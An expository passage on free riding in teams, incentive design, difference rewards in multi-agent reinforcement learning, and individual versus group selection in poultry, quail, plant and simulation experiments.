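| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 3.13 | 2.0 | 1.37 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 1.375 | 15.13 | 5.0 | 6.62 |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.1 | 0.035 |

In the last case, individual pay leaves everyone worse off than if nobody had worked. An effort of 1 adds 1 to a member's own record and costs 0.5, so each member gains 0.5 by working, whatever the others do. But when all four work, each member's three colleagues lower that member's record by 0.2 each, which leaves pay of 0.4 for an effort that cost 0.5. If only one member stopped working, that member would do even worse, with −0.6. This social dilemma arises whenever the harm to each colleague exceeds a/(2(n − 1)), which is one sixth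 here.

Combining individual and group pay can produce efficient effort. If a third of pay depends on a member's own record and two thirds on an equal share of the total, effort is ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.1 = 0.4, the efficient level. When b is positive, both kinds of pay produce too little effort, so any mix of them does too.

The model assumes that help and harm follow automatically from effort. But a clerk may be able to respond to pay either by typing faster or by picking out easy forms, and picking out easy forms can raise the clerk's count without adding to the total.

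### Why members can't share their way to efficiency

Equal sharing gave too little effort in all four cases, and no other way of dividing the total would have fixed this. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that when members divide all of their output among themselves and pay can depend only on the total, no division rule makes efficient effort a Nash equilibrium, so free riding persists. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, lecture notes that fill gaps in the proof, sets out the conditions: there are at least two members, output rises smoothly with everyone's effort without increasing returns, and members care only about their money and their own effort, valuing each extra unit of money equally.

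This is partly because, at the efficient level of effort, a little more effort costs a member exactly what it adds to output, so the member will supply it only if paid the full addition. In a group of four, each member would have to receive that full addition, and the group would have to pay out four times what it had gained.

That argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. Border's full proof shows why sharply cutting everyone's pay when output falls just below a target also fails. Take the four members with no spillovers, who each make an effort of 1 and together produce 4. Any one of them could let output slip by 0.01 and save about 0.01 in effort. Since nobody knows who did it, the group has to deter all four, so each member's pay must fall by about 0.01. Total pay must then fall by about 0.04, but a group that always shares out its whole output has only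 0.01 less to share. The theorem does not apply to the one-third blend described above, because that blend uses individual records.

Holmstrom's remedy is to have an outsider keep what the members do not receive. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. With a target of 4 and a bonus of 0.75, each of the four members gains 0.25 by working and loses the whole bonus by slacking even slightly. The outsider keeps the remaining 1 and, unlike the monitor in Alchian and Demsetz's account, doesn't have to watch anybody. Holmstrom concluded that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships.

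The remedy also has weaknesses. If output falls to 3.99, the outsider keeps all of it instead of 1, and so could profit by bribing one member to slack. Nobody working is also an equilibrium, because a member whose three colleagues do nothing would need an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to earn 0.75. And if output depends partly on luck, a diligent team may miss its target. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that the remedy does not generally work when members dislike risk. However, that dislike can help a partnership that uses what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. The members still receive the whole output between them, and for some groups the threat is enough to produce efficient effort.

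Free riding can also disappear because of how effort turns into output. *The O-ring theory*, which builds on Kremer's model, describes production in which any worker's slacking is certain to bring punishment on the whole team, so nobody can rely on the others' effort to avoid it. Free riding also disappears if a four-member group produces four times the lowest effort among its members and shares the output equally. If three members choose the efficient effort of 1, the fourth does best by matching them. The group can still get stuck at a lower effort, as in other weakest-link games.

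### Bonuses that depend on a colleague's result

Fleckinger and colleagues study how an employer who can't see effort or impose fines can get everyone to work at the lowest cost. Suppose two salespeople each succeed with probability 0.8 if both work, and working costs each of them 1. If one slacks, that person's chance falls to 0.4, and the colleague's falls to 0.6 because their products are complementary.

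A bonus must be 2.5 whether it rewards a member's own success or joint success, because working raises the chance of either by 0.4 (from 0.24 to 0.64 for joint success). The employer expects to pay 2.0 per person if the bonus is for own success, but only 1.6 if it is for joint success, which happens 64% of the time. The group bonus is cheaper because a colleague's success is further evidence that a member worked.

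If two workers sell competing products, one person's effort lowers the other's chance of success. The cheapest way to motivate them is then to pay a bonus to a worker who succeeds while the other fails. If neither affects the other and their luck is unrelated, paying each for their own success is enough. Shared luck is another reason to compare people. The results of traders in the same market rise and fall together, and comparing them removes the market's effect. Holmstrom made the same point in 1982, writing that competition is worthless in itself and useful only for the information it provides.

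For harmful effort, this advice is the opposite of what the spillover model suggests, where individual pay made members work too hard and adding group pay restrained them. Here the employer wants full effort regardless of the harm and uses competition to get it cheaply. Fleckinger and colleagues also note that members have a reason to sabotage one another under competitive pay and to help one another under group pay.

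A modular task doesn't always call for purely individual pay either. Kambhampati (2024) considers identical workers who do not affect one another and an employer who doesn't know all the actions they could take. To get the best worst-case result, the employer must make each worker's pay depend on another's performance. When there are two workers who can each only succeed or fail, each worker's pay must rise with the other's success.

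### Repeated work and mutual monitoring

Holmstrom's theorem describes a single round of work, but colleagues usually work together repeatedly. In the earlier example of four members with no spillovers and equal shares, each member has a surplus of 0.5 per round at efficient effort. A member who cuts effort to 0.25 while the others maintain theirs gets about 0.78. If the others respond by permanently cutting their own effort to 0.25, everyone gets about 0.22 from then on. The slacker gains 0.28 once and loses 0.28 in every later round, so slacking isn't worthwhile if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. This threshold is the same for any size of group.

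In this example, output depends only on effort, so a drop in the total proves that someone slacked. When luck also matters, colleagues have to see one another's work, or they may blame slacking for a drop caused by bad luck.

*Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001) studies how an employer should pay people who work together repeatedly. In Fleckinger and colleagues' version, two members can see each other's effort but the employer can't. Suppose each succeeds with probability 0.8 when working and 0.4 when slacking, whatever the other does, and effort again costs 1. In a single round, a bonus for joint success must be 3.125 to make effort worthwhile. This costs the employer 2.0 per person on average, the same as individual bonuses.

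If the work continues and the next round counts nine tenths as much as this one, a joint bonus of about 2.16 is enough, at an average cost of 1.38. A member who slacks also loses future bonuses, because the colleague then stops working too. Individual bonuses don't create this threat, since neither member's pay depends on the other's work. In *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives*, Arya, Fellingham and Glover likewise find that a group measure can be worth using even when individual measures exist, because it gives managers both a reason to monitor one another and a means of punishment.

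This reply weakens the case against group pay, but only for groups whose members know who is slacking and expect to stay together. Members who carry out the threat to stop working also hurt themselves, and it is still an equilibrium for both members to slack forever. Repetition can also hurt an employer who uses competitive pay, because patient colleagues can agree to put in little effort and share the prizes.

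Observing effort is sometimes not enough, because team members may work hard in support of the wrong person. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) discusses cycling teams, in which each rider knows more than the others about his own form that day. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his managers had riders support an unwell contender for the overall title on a day when Cavendish was strong.

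The employer could also ask members to report on one another. In a scheme that Fleckinger and colleagues describe, a member earns a bonus for reporting that a colleague slacked, but pays a fine larger than the bonus if the colleague then succeeds. If the bonus and fine are set correctly, honest reports and efficient effort form an equilibrium, and the employer pays no more than if it could see everything. But the scheme is vulnerable to side deals, because the members would do better if both slacked and each vouched for the other.

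### Paying marginal contributions

Another approach is to pay each member the difference that member makes:

Mᵢ = (output with member i's action) − (output without it)

Member i can't affect the second term, so the measure is aligned, and it gives the member the whole of each gain in output. An equal share is also aligned but gives the member only a fraction. In the spillover model, a member whose effort is x has a marginal contribution of [a + (n − 1)b]x. A member paid this amount chooses the efficient effort whether b is positive or negative. As with any aligned measure, the group can still be stuck in an inferior equilibrium that no member can leave on their own.

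Whether these payments add up to the output depends on how members' efforts interact. The payments equal the output in the spillover model, because each member's effort has the same effect whatever the others do. But the two loaders each have a marginal contribution of 80 crates, so the firm would owe them for 160 crates when they load only 100 a day. If output is zero when neither member works, the excess of 60 equals the second difference, D. When D is negative, the payments fall short of the output. For example, two pilots who each have a 0.9 chance of success and back each other up have a 0.99 chance together. Each adds only 0.09, so together they would be paid for 0.18 of a flight.

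Charging each loader a fixed fee of 30 crates would bring their pay down to 100 without changing their incentives. But the budget would balance only at the planned output, so an outsider would again have to cover the difference at any other level.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, devised a related rule for a company whose division managers know things that its head does not. Suppose the head has one machine to allocate, which would earn 10 in division A and 6 in division B. If B's manager receives only B's profit, the manager can get 6 instead of nothing by claiming that the machine would earn 12 there. Under Groves's rule, each manager receives their own division's profit plus the profit that the head expects the other divisions to make, minus a fixed charge. Before the charge, B's manager would now get 6 by lying and 10 by being honest.

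Groves saw no reason why these payments should sum to any set share of the company's profit. He also found that simple profit sharing would induce honest reports and good decisions, though everyone would share the cost of one manager's mistake. This doesn't contradict Holmstrom, because managers in Groves's model have no private cost of effort, so even one extra penny motivates them.

Marginal contributions are hard to measure in practice because nobody observes the group's output without the member. An employer can send one loader home for a day, but the load may differ that day and the other loader may work differently. The employer must also decide what takes the absent member's place. If nobody replaces a relay runner, the team doesn't finish, so the runner's contribution is the entire result. Compared with an average replacement, the same runner may contribute a few tenths of a second.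 *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that the score is factored whichever fixed action replaces the member's own. The choice still affects how much each member receives and how much noise remains in the score.

Researchers in multi-agent learning, where several programs learn by trial and error to do a joint task, call such scores difference rewards. They can often calculate how the group would have done without one program, or run the task again without it. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that subtracting this result from the group's score removes some of the noise that other members' actions create. In the office of 100 clerks, subtracting the other 99 counts from the total gives each clerk a score no noisier than their own count.

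A common descendant of difference rewards compares an action with an average instead of with the member's absence. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the formula:

Advantage of i = Q(s, actions taken) − average of Q(s, others' actions, a′)

Q is the group's estimated future reward in situation s. The average covers every action a′ that program i might have chosen, with each action weighted by its probability, so a program receives credit only for doing better than it usually would. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these baselines as widely used.

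Even when a computer can rerun a task without one member, the comparison may not isolate that member's contribution. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tested a system in which several programs each handle one region of a medical image and another combines their findings into a report. To score one regional program, the researchers regenerated the report without its findings. But the change in quality also depended on how well the combining program handled an unfamiliar kind of input. A single reward shared by all the programs worked well enough, and the researchers concluded that this system did not need separate credit for each program.

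*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) helps explain why results can differ. It treats a shared reward as the special case in which nothing is subtracted, and proves a condition under which subtracting the result the group would get without a program makes learning less noisy. The condition requires that the program's own action not affect the amount subtracted. Subtraction therefore does not always help, and subtracting a poor estimate of the result without the program may be worse than subtracting nothing.

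### Effort, helping and sharing knowledge

In the models so far, members choose only how hard to work or what to report. Siemsen, Balasubramanian and Roth (2007), in *Incentives That Induce Task-Related Effort, Helping, and Knowledge Sharing in Workgroups*, distinguish three ways one employee can affect another. In an outcome linkage, one employee's task affects the result of another's, as on an assembly line. In a help linkage, employees can put effort directly into a colleague's task. In a knowledge linkage, they can share knowledge that makes a colleague more productive. Siemsen and colleagues model two employees whose pay rises in proportion to results, and weigh the benefits of cooperation against the risk each employee bears when pay depends on uncertain results.

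Their most surprising finding is that knowledge sharing needs both individual and group incentives, because one person has to explain and another has to learn. Suppose explaining a trick costs an experienced worker 1, and learning it costs a new colleague 3 but lets the colleague produce 5 more. Under individual pay, the experienced worker receives nothing for explaining it. Under equal sharing, each would receive 2.5, so the experienced worker would explain the trick but the colleague wouldn't bother to learn it. If half of pay is individual and half is an equal share, the experienced worker receives 1.25 and the colleague 3.75, which is enough to cover both their costs.

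Siemsen and colleagues also surveyed staff at an aircraft parts manufacturer, a public utility, a food company and a university's computing department. According to Boise State University's 2012 summary of the article, when individual rewards were also present, group rewards did more to make employees feel that the company rewarded knowledge sharing. That feeling motivated employees more when they thought their knowledge would be useful to the recipient. Both results fit the model. But response rates ranged from 11% to 54%, and the survey measured perceptions and motivation, not output. It supports the claim that employees see the two kinds of reward as complementary, but it doesn't show that a firm would produce more by combining them.

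## Breeding experiments: selecting the best individuals or the best groups

A poultry breeder who wants more eggs from each cage may get fewer by breeding from the hens that lay the most. Several hens usually share a cage, and one may lay more than the rest because she keeps them away from the feed. If her daughters inherit this behaviour and live together, each will try to keep the others from the feed, and the cage's total may fall.

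The same problem can occur in plants. *Associative Effects*, a textbook chapter on the genetics of social traits, describes barley trials that Wiebe and colleagues published in 1963. Varieties that yielded well in mixed plots yielded poorly in plots of their own, and the highest yields in single-variety plots came from varieties that had done badly in the mixture. A farmer who kept seed from the highest-yielding plants in the mixture would have had a poorer crop.

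### Direct and social genetic effects

Griffing (1967), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I*, extended the theory of selective breeding to such cases. The standard theory treats an animal's record, such as its weight or its number of eggs, as the sum of an inherited part and an environmental part. Griffing added the effects of its group mates' genes. Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk developed the model further in *Multilevel selection 1* (2007). In their form, the record of animal i in a group of n is

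zᵢ = μ + dᵢ + (sum of the other members' s) + eᵢ

The population average is μ, and eᵢ covers everything that isn't inherited. The direct genetic effect, dᵢ, is what the animal's genes do to its own record. The social genetic effect, sᵢ, is what they do to the record of each mate. An animal's total effect on the group's output is therefore

tᵢ = dᵢ + (n − 1)sᵢ

This has the same form as the value of a unit of effort in the spillover model of pay, a + (n − 1)b. An animal's own s never appears in its own record. *Associative Effects* illustrates the consequence with four unrelated animals in one group, a population average of 20 and no environmental effects:

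| Animal | Direct effect d | Social effect s on each mate | Total effect t | Own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −4 | −3 | 33 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 2 | 26 |
| 3 | −6 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | −8 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Animal 1 has the best individual record but the worst total effect. Offspring inherit, on average, half of each parent's total effect, so breeding from the two animals with the best records, 1 and 2, gives an expected average of 19.5 in the next generation. Breeding from the two with the worst records gives 20.5. The best pair is 2 and 4, which gives 21.5, but ranking the animals by individual record would not select that pair.

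### Why one response can be negative and the other can't

Breeders call the change in the average from one generation to the next the response to selection. It depends on how closely the score they select on goes with the total effect that parents pass on:

response = i × (covariance of score and t) / (standard deviation of score)

Here i is the selection intensity, which measures how far the chosen parents are above the average. Let V_d be the variance of direct effects, V_s the variance of social effects and C the covariance between the two effects. C is negative if animals that do well tend to harm their group mates.

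If the score is an animal's own record and the group members are unrelated, the covariance is

V_d + (n − 1)C

The record contains the animal's own d but not its own s, so selection changes social effects only to the extent that they correlate with direct effects. If C is negative enough, the whole expression is negative and the average falls.

If the score is the group's total, each member contributes its d once and its s to n − 1 mates. The total therefore contains the full t of every member, and its covariance with one member's t is the variance of t:

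V_t = V_d + 2(n − 1)C + (n − 1)²V_s

A variance can't be negative, so the expected response to group selection can't be either.

With n = 4, both variances equal to 1 and a covariance of −0.5, the expression is 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5 for individual selection and 1 + 6 × (−0.5) + 9 = 7 for group selection. These numbers overstate the difference between the methods because group totals vary more than individual records. With no environmental variation, the standard deviations are 2 for individual records and about 5.3 for group totals, so one unit of selection intensity lowers the average by 0.25 under individual selection and raises it by about 1.3 under group selection.

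Individual selection backfires whenever C is below −V_d/(n − 1). With equal variances, this happens when the correlation between direct and social effects is below −1/3 in groups of four, or below −1/15 in groups of 16. But larger groups do not always make the problem worse, because the effect on each mate may shrink. An animal that eats 500 grams of a fixed food supply takes the same total from its mates in any group, so each mate loses less in a larger one. A tree that shades its neighbours, however, may harm each one just as much however many there are.

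When animals have no effect on one another, V_s and C are zero and the task is modular. Group selection still works, but *Associative Effects* shows that in groups of n animals its response is only 1/√n of the response to individual selection, or half in groups of four and a fifth in groups of 25. The response is smaller because a group's total, like the office total used to score clerks, makes it hard to tell how much each member contributed.

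Real traits can fall between these extremes. For the survival of hens in cages of four, one set of estimates puts V_d at 915, V_s at 134 and C at +62. The predicted gains from selecting among unrelated hens are then 9.73 days for individual selection and 9.63 days for group selection, per unit of selection intensity. A mixed score does better than either:

score = own record + g × (sum of mates' records)

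A weight g of 0 gives individual selection, and a g of 1 gives group selection. At g = 0.5, the predicted gain is 10.68 days.

When social effects are large, the best score can count an animal's own high record against it. This happens in groups of ten if V_d is 100, V_s is 20, C is zero and the remaining variance is 100. A high record suggests that the animal has helpful mates, which would also explain why the others in the group are doing well, so the animal itself deserves less credit for their performance.

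The guarantee for group selection also requires group size to stay the same. *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II* (Griffing, 1968) shows that when animals are selected in groups of one size and their descendants live in groups of another, neither individual nor group selection ensures that the average will not fall.

### Muir's hens

The best-known test of group selection in farm animals began in 1982 with White Leghorns, a breed kept for its eggs. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed each sire's daughters in a shared cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in generation 2 to 8.8% in generation 6. Most of the improvement in survival came by generation 3.

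Egg production rose as well. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days of the year, and the rate of laying from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hen-days. Eggs per hen housed, which counts the hens that died, rose from 91 to 237, and the mass of eggs per hen from 5.1 to 13.4 kilograms. Egg weight did not change. If the hens had lived longer but kept laying at the old rate, each would have produced about 181 eggs, so longer survival accounts for well over half of the gain in egg numbers.

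Muir also kept an unselected control line with about as many breeding birds. Its hens lived in one-bird cages, and their mortality in generation 6 was 9.1%. Selected hens in shared cages therefore died no more often than unselected hens living alone. The comparison doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages that year, so better feed or management might explain some of the fall from 68%. The experiment also had no line selected on individual records. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, describe the hen work as a direct comparison of individual and group selection, but the individually selected birds came from a commercial line with a different history.

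That comparison put three lines into the same 12-bird cages, with full light and untrimmed beaks. Egg producers often trim beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking, so these conditions were harsher than normal. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (2014) reports mortality at 58 weeks of age:

| Line | History | Mortality in 12-bird cages |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | Bred from the control line by group selection | 20% |
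| Control | Unselected, from an early sample of a commercial line | 54% |
| Commercial | Sampled from the same commercial line 20 years later | 89% |

The selected and control lines had the same ancestors and lived under the same conditions, so the difference between 20% and 54% is good evidence that group selection changed the birds. The commercial line's 89% is harder to interpret. Its breeders had selected for productivity for two decades, during which other genetic changes could have accumulated by chance or through selection for other traits. They had also tested the birds in single-bird cages, whereas Griffing's individual selection uses records from animals in groups.

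A record from a single-bird cage contains the hen's direct effect and no social effects. If a hen's direct effect is the same alone and in company, selecting on this record still changes the average in shared cages in proportion to V_d + (n − 1)C. The egg records are consistent with a negative C. In single-bird cages, the commercial hens laid the most, followed by the selected line and then the control. In 12-bird cages, the selected hens produced more than either of the others.

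Muir had chosen families by how long their hens survived and how much they laid in shared cages. The resulting birds became known as "kinder, gentler" hens, though the name fits only some of their behaviour. In a companion paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) found fewer aggressive acts among selected hens than among control hens in 12-bird cages, and the most among commercial hens. In staged contests between pairs, however, selected and control hens did not differ, and selected males were more aggressive than control males and tended to dominate them.

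### Experiments that compare the two methods

Charles Goodnight's 1985 experiment compared individual and group selection for larger leaf area in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant of the mustard family. According to *Associative Effects*, he grew the plants in groups of 16 unrelated individuals. When he selected individual plants, their offspring had a smaller leaf area. When he selected whole groups, the average leaf area per plant increased. This is the clearest demonstration of a reversed response, because the individual plants were measured while competing with one another.

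In experiments in the 1970s, Michael Wade started 48 populations of flour beetles with 16 beetles each and counted the beetles after 37 days. Under group selection, he took sets of 16 founders from the largest population until it ran out, then from the second largest, and so on until he had 48 new populations. In the control, he drew the founders at random. The selected populations became much larger than the controls, and their members ate one another less often.

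Natural selection among individuals could act within both sets of populations during the 37 days, so Wade's result shows that choosing populations has an additional effect. The control did not test what would happen if a breeder selected individual beetles. It would also be hard to decide which beetles to select, since a single beetle has no population size.

Muir compared two ways of scoring individuals in Japanese quail, which often attack and eat one another. He kept 16 birds in each cage and selected for weight at six weeks, using a statistical model to separate direct from social effects. He bred one line from the birds with the best estimated direct effects and another from those with the best estimated total effects. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports the results after 23 hatches, about six generations. Selection on the total effect added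 0.52 grams per hatch (standard error 0.25). Selection on the direct effect alone added no weight, and deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch.

The birds came from one population and shared the same conditions, so this comparison avoids the main weaknesses of the comparison with commercial hens. But each method had only one line, and two small lines can diverge by chance. The result is also weaker than the reversal in Goodnight's plants, because direct selection failed to raise weight but did not clearly lower it.

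Muir's first estimates for the quail had predicted a reversal. With V_d at 33.7, C at −5.5 and 15 mates per bird, V_d + (n − 1)C is −48.8. Birds in the same cage also share non-genetic conditions, and ignoring this can distort such estimates. When Muir, Bijma and Schinckel adjusted for it, V_d became 24.6 and C became −1.2. The sum is then +6.6, so the model predicts a small gain. The sign of a prediction can therefore depend on how well the analysis separates genetic effects from the effects of a shared cage.

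Muir and colleagues applied the same selection method to two sets of quail that differed only in whether birds shared cages with half-siblings or with birds from different sire families. They scored a bird that died as weighing nothing, so selection favored survival as well as growth. A new selection cycle began with each hatch, about five times per generation. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per cycle in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, where the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The model had predicted gains of 1.8 and 0.1 grams. Over the later cycles, 6.6% of the birds in family cages died from fighting and cannibalism, compared with 8.5% in mixed cages.

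Family housing also did better than the line selected on estimated total effects, which had gained only 0.52 grams per cycle. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* attributes that disappointing result mainly to errors in the estimated variances and covariances, which selection also changes. In theory, few methods should do better than selection on total effects if the breeder knows every animal's direct and social effects. Housing relatives together provides some of the same information without requiring the breeder to estimate social effects.

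### From shared cages to commercial breeding

Commercial breeders can't copy Muir's method directly. Ellen (2009) explains in *Genetics of survival in cannibalistic laying hens* that they house the birds they may breed from individually to record how many eggs each one lays. She proposed keeping these birds alone, housing their full sisters in family groups, and selecting the birds based on how their sisters fared. The sisters' records include social effects that can't be measured in a bird caged alone.

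Ellen also estimated the inherited variation in survival time that selection could act on. In three lines of laying hens, social effects accounted for about two thirds of it, and conventional methods largely missed these effects. In her selection experiment, mortality was 10% lower than in the control after one generation but not significantly different in the second, apparently because of environmental factors. Her mixed results are a useful counterweight to Muir's, which came from a line that began with very high mortality.

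Two traits of the same animal can differ in how much they depend on other animals. *Associative Effects* reports a study by Bergsma and colleagues of more than 14,000 pigs in pens of 6 to 12. For growth rate, the variance of direct effects was 21% of the variance in the pigs' records, and the variance of total effects was 71%. For back-fat thickness, the figures were 35% and 41%. The second percentage can exceed 100 because total effects include a pig's effects on other animals, which are missing from its own record. Selecting individual pigs for leanness would therefore miss little of the useful variation, but selecting them for growth would miss most of it.

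Breeders have found feather damage to be a practical measure in hens. A hen's missing feathers mainly show that she was pecked, so in a cage of unrelated birds they don't show who pecked her. Osorio-Gallardo and Bijma (2025), in *Comparison of linear mixed models for genetic feather score analysis*, point out that when all the hens in a cage have the same father, bad plumage reflects both how readily his daughters peck and how readily they become victims. A breeder can then select against both tendencies without identifying the peckers.

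Osorio-Gallardo and Bijma tested this on records from 111,761 hens, the daughters of 2,104 sires, in 12,650 cages. Observers had scored feathers as intact, damaged or missing, without noting which hen had which score. The researchers tested six statistical models by hiding a tenth of the cages at a time and predicting their scores from the rest. The estimated accuracy was around 0.6, where 1 means perfect knowledge of a sire's genetic merit. Cage averages worked as well as individual scores, and the simplest model, which fitted only an effect for the sire, performed best overall. Some breeding companies already include feather scores in their selection. The study shows that these scores can predict the plumage of a sire's other daughters, but it does not show how much selecting on them has reduced mortality.

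Since the European Union banned conventional cages in 2012, hens in Europe have increasingly lived in large flocks. Flocks of thousands have a further problem called piling, where birds crowd together so densely that some may overheat or suffocate. In *Genetic parameters and genomic prediction accuracy for piling behaviour*, Osorio-Gallardo, van Putten and colleagues (2026) fitted 1,441 hens with small backpacks carrying printed markers and filmed them for nine days in 12 pens of about 120. Cameras and software detected 115 piles, and the researchers recorded the order in which birds joined each pile, for up to 20 birds per pile.

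Fewer than half of the hens appeared in a recorded pile. Genes accounted for about 11% of the variation in whether a hen joined at least one pile, and about 5% of the variation in whether she joined a given pile. The researchers predict that selection could reduce participation by 21–42%, depending on the measure.

Unlike egg counts, this individual score records a behaviour that can harm other birds, so selecting against that behaviour could help the flock even though the breeder judges hens one at a time. But the researchers modelled only each hen's own tendency to join piles. A hen who rarely piles but attracts others when she does would have a good score. Griffing's warning about selecting animals in groups of one size and keeping them in groups of another also applies, because the pens held about 120 birds and commercial flocks hold thousands.

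### Group selection or kin selection?

Biologists can describe what happened in Muir's cages in two ways. One uses William Hamilton's theory of kin selection, published in the 1960s, which explains how genes for helping others can spread. Selection favours an act that lowers the helper's reproductive success by c and raises that of others by b if rb > c, where r is the relatedness between them. Half-sisters have an r of 0.25. On this account, genes for restraint spread because the cagemates that a gentle hen spares often carry the same genes.

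Multilevel selection theory divides selection into a part within groups and a part between them. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* defines group selection as the second part, the covariance between a group's average genetic value and its average fitness (its members' reproductive success). On this account, restraint spreads because gentle families leave more offspring than violent ones.

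The model that Bijma and colleagues developed covers both descriptions with one expression. If all members of a group are related by r, and the breeder gives mates' records a weight of g, the covariance between the score and the total effect is

[g + r + (n − 2)gr] × V_t + (1 − g)(1 − r) × [V_d + (n − 1)C]

Swapping g and r leaves this unchanged. In the earlier example with n = 4, V_t was 7 and V_d + (n − 1)C was −0.5. With those values, the result is 3.25 both for selecting full sisters on their own records (r = 0.5, g = 0) and for selecting unrelated hens with half weight on their mates' records (r = 0, g = 0.5).

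The two methods agree because both supply the missing information about how a hen affects her cage mates. The cage's total includes that effect directly. When a hen lives with her sisters, her own record depends on how they treat her, and because sisters share genes, this is a clue to how she treats others. Very little relatedness can be enough. In the example, individual selection gives a positive response once relatedness (r) exceeds 1/15, about half that of first cousins.

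Muir used both relatedness and weight on mates, because he housed half-sisters together and selected on the result of the whole cage. The formula predicts the same response whether theorists call this group selection or kin selection. However, relatedness and the weight on mates have different effects on how much the scores vary, so two schemes with the same covariance can produce gains of different sizes.

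Goodnight (2005) goes further in *Multilevel selection*, arguing that Hamilton's rule itself combines group selection, individual selection and heritability. Others doubt that kin selection and multilevel selection are equivalent in all situations. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, a review of the controversy, considers the disagreement partly philosophical, so neither theory nor experiments alone can settle it. It also notes that laboratory and field studies have shown that populations respond to group selection, but that many biologists still dispute whether such selection produces traits that exist for the good of the group.

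A breeder who selects whole families has fewer families to breed from than one who selects individuals, which increases inbreeding and the chance of losing useful genes. Muir and colleagues therefore recommend housing relatives together but selecting individuals. With their estimates for quail, giving cage mates' records a fifth of the weight of a bird's own record produced nearly as much gain as full group selection, as long as the cage mates were at least half-siblings.

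### Groups whose members have different roles

Griffing's model is not fully general, because it assumes that an animal has the same effect on any cage mate. It therefore includes spillovers but no interaction effects, and the best possible cage consists of the hens with the highest total effects.

Smaldino (2014), in *The cultural evolution of emergent group-level traits*, argues that many important properties of human groups exist only at the level of the group, because they depend on how members with different roles are organised. A driver who needs a navigator gains little from the help of a second driver, yet standard models of cooperation assume that one cooperator is as good as another. Smaldino concludes that selection on such organised groups differs in kind from group selection in the usual theory, and that focusing only on cooperation misses an essential feature of human societies.

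Rally crews illustrate the difference. Suppose half the people in a population can only drive and half can only navigate. A crew with one of each scores 10, and any other pair scores 0. If people pair up at random, half the crews are mixed and the average score is 5. Now suppose a selector keeps only the successful crews. Half their members are drivers and half are navigators, as before. If they train successors of their own kind, who then pair up at random, the average is again 5, and it stays at 5 however often the selector repeats the procedure.

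The usual measure of group selection is also zero in this example. A crew's share of drivers can be 0, one half or 1, and crews with one half score highest, so share and score have no covariance across crews. But if each successful crew trains a new crew with the same two roles, every crew in the next round scores 10.

Geneticists similarly distinguish two ways of forming new groups. In a migrant pool, members of the selected groups mix before they form new ones. In a propagule pool, each selected group founds new groups as a unit. *Associative Effects* explains that mixing passes on only additive effects, while reproduction by whole groups can also preserve the benefits of particular combinations. A division of roles may therefore be lost in mixing, whereas social effects like those in Muir's hens survive because each bird carries its own s into the next cage.

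One could object to Smaldino that none of this requires a new kind of trait. The two members' skills and the interaction effect between them still determine the crew's score, and anyone who knows the skills and the scoring rule can predict it. He could reply that the prediction requires knowing the combination of skills, and that each person's skill on its own or the crew's average isn't enough. On that point, the two sides may disagree more about what to call a trait than about how crews behave.

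Inheritance is a harder problem for Smaldino's proposal. Selection can improve an organisation only if new groups copy it with reasonable accuracy, and people who leave a successful firm or village may keep their skills but lose the roles they had among its other members. Unlike caged hens, people can use written rules, training and apprenticeships to help a new group reproduce the roles of an old one. Smaldino's article is conceptual and does not measure how faithfully human groups copy one another. Experimenters can control the copying when they select groups of digital organisms or eliminate groups of people in a public goods game, but we don't know how often whole patterns of roles pass from one group to the next outside the laboratory.

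## Computer simulations of individual and group rewards

A computer simulation can compare individual and group selection across thousands of kinds of interaction, with every payoff set by the researcher, whereas a breeding experiment takes years and tests one species in one kind of group. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business*, Ladley, Wilkinson and Young (2013), inspired partly by Muir's hens, made this comparison for 14,641 two-player games.

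In each game, both players choose between two actions, which Ladley and colleagues call cooperating and defecting for convenience. Four payoffs define the game: what a player gets when both cooperate, when only that player cooperates, when only that player defects, and when both defect. Each payoff can take any of 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 11⁴, or 14,641, possible combinations.

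### Copying the best players or the best groups

The simulated population has 64 players in eight groups of eight. Each player plays 200 rounds of the same game with each of the seven others in its group. A strategy is a string of 11 zeros and ones. Eight of the digits fix the player's response to each possible sequence of the partner's last three actions, and the other three supply an imaginary history for the opening rounds. This allows 2,048 different strategies, and the players start with random ones.

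After every generation, the program adds up the scores and builds a new population. Under individual selection, it copies the 32 players with the highest scores and fills the other 32 places with new strategies, each made by joining the first part of one successful strategy to the last part of another. It then shuffles all 64 players into new groups. Under group selection, it copies the four groups with the highest totals intact and builds four more from their members, whatever those members scored individually. A new strategy has a 5% chance of a random change in one digit. Ladley and colleagues ran each simulation for 1,000 generations, although scores usually settled after about 100, and ran 1,000 simulations for each game and selection method.

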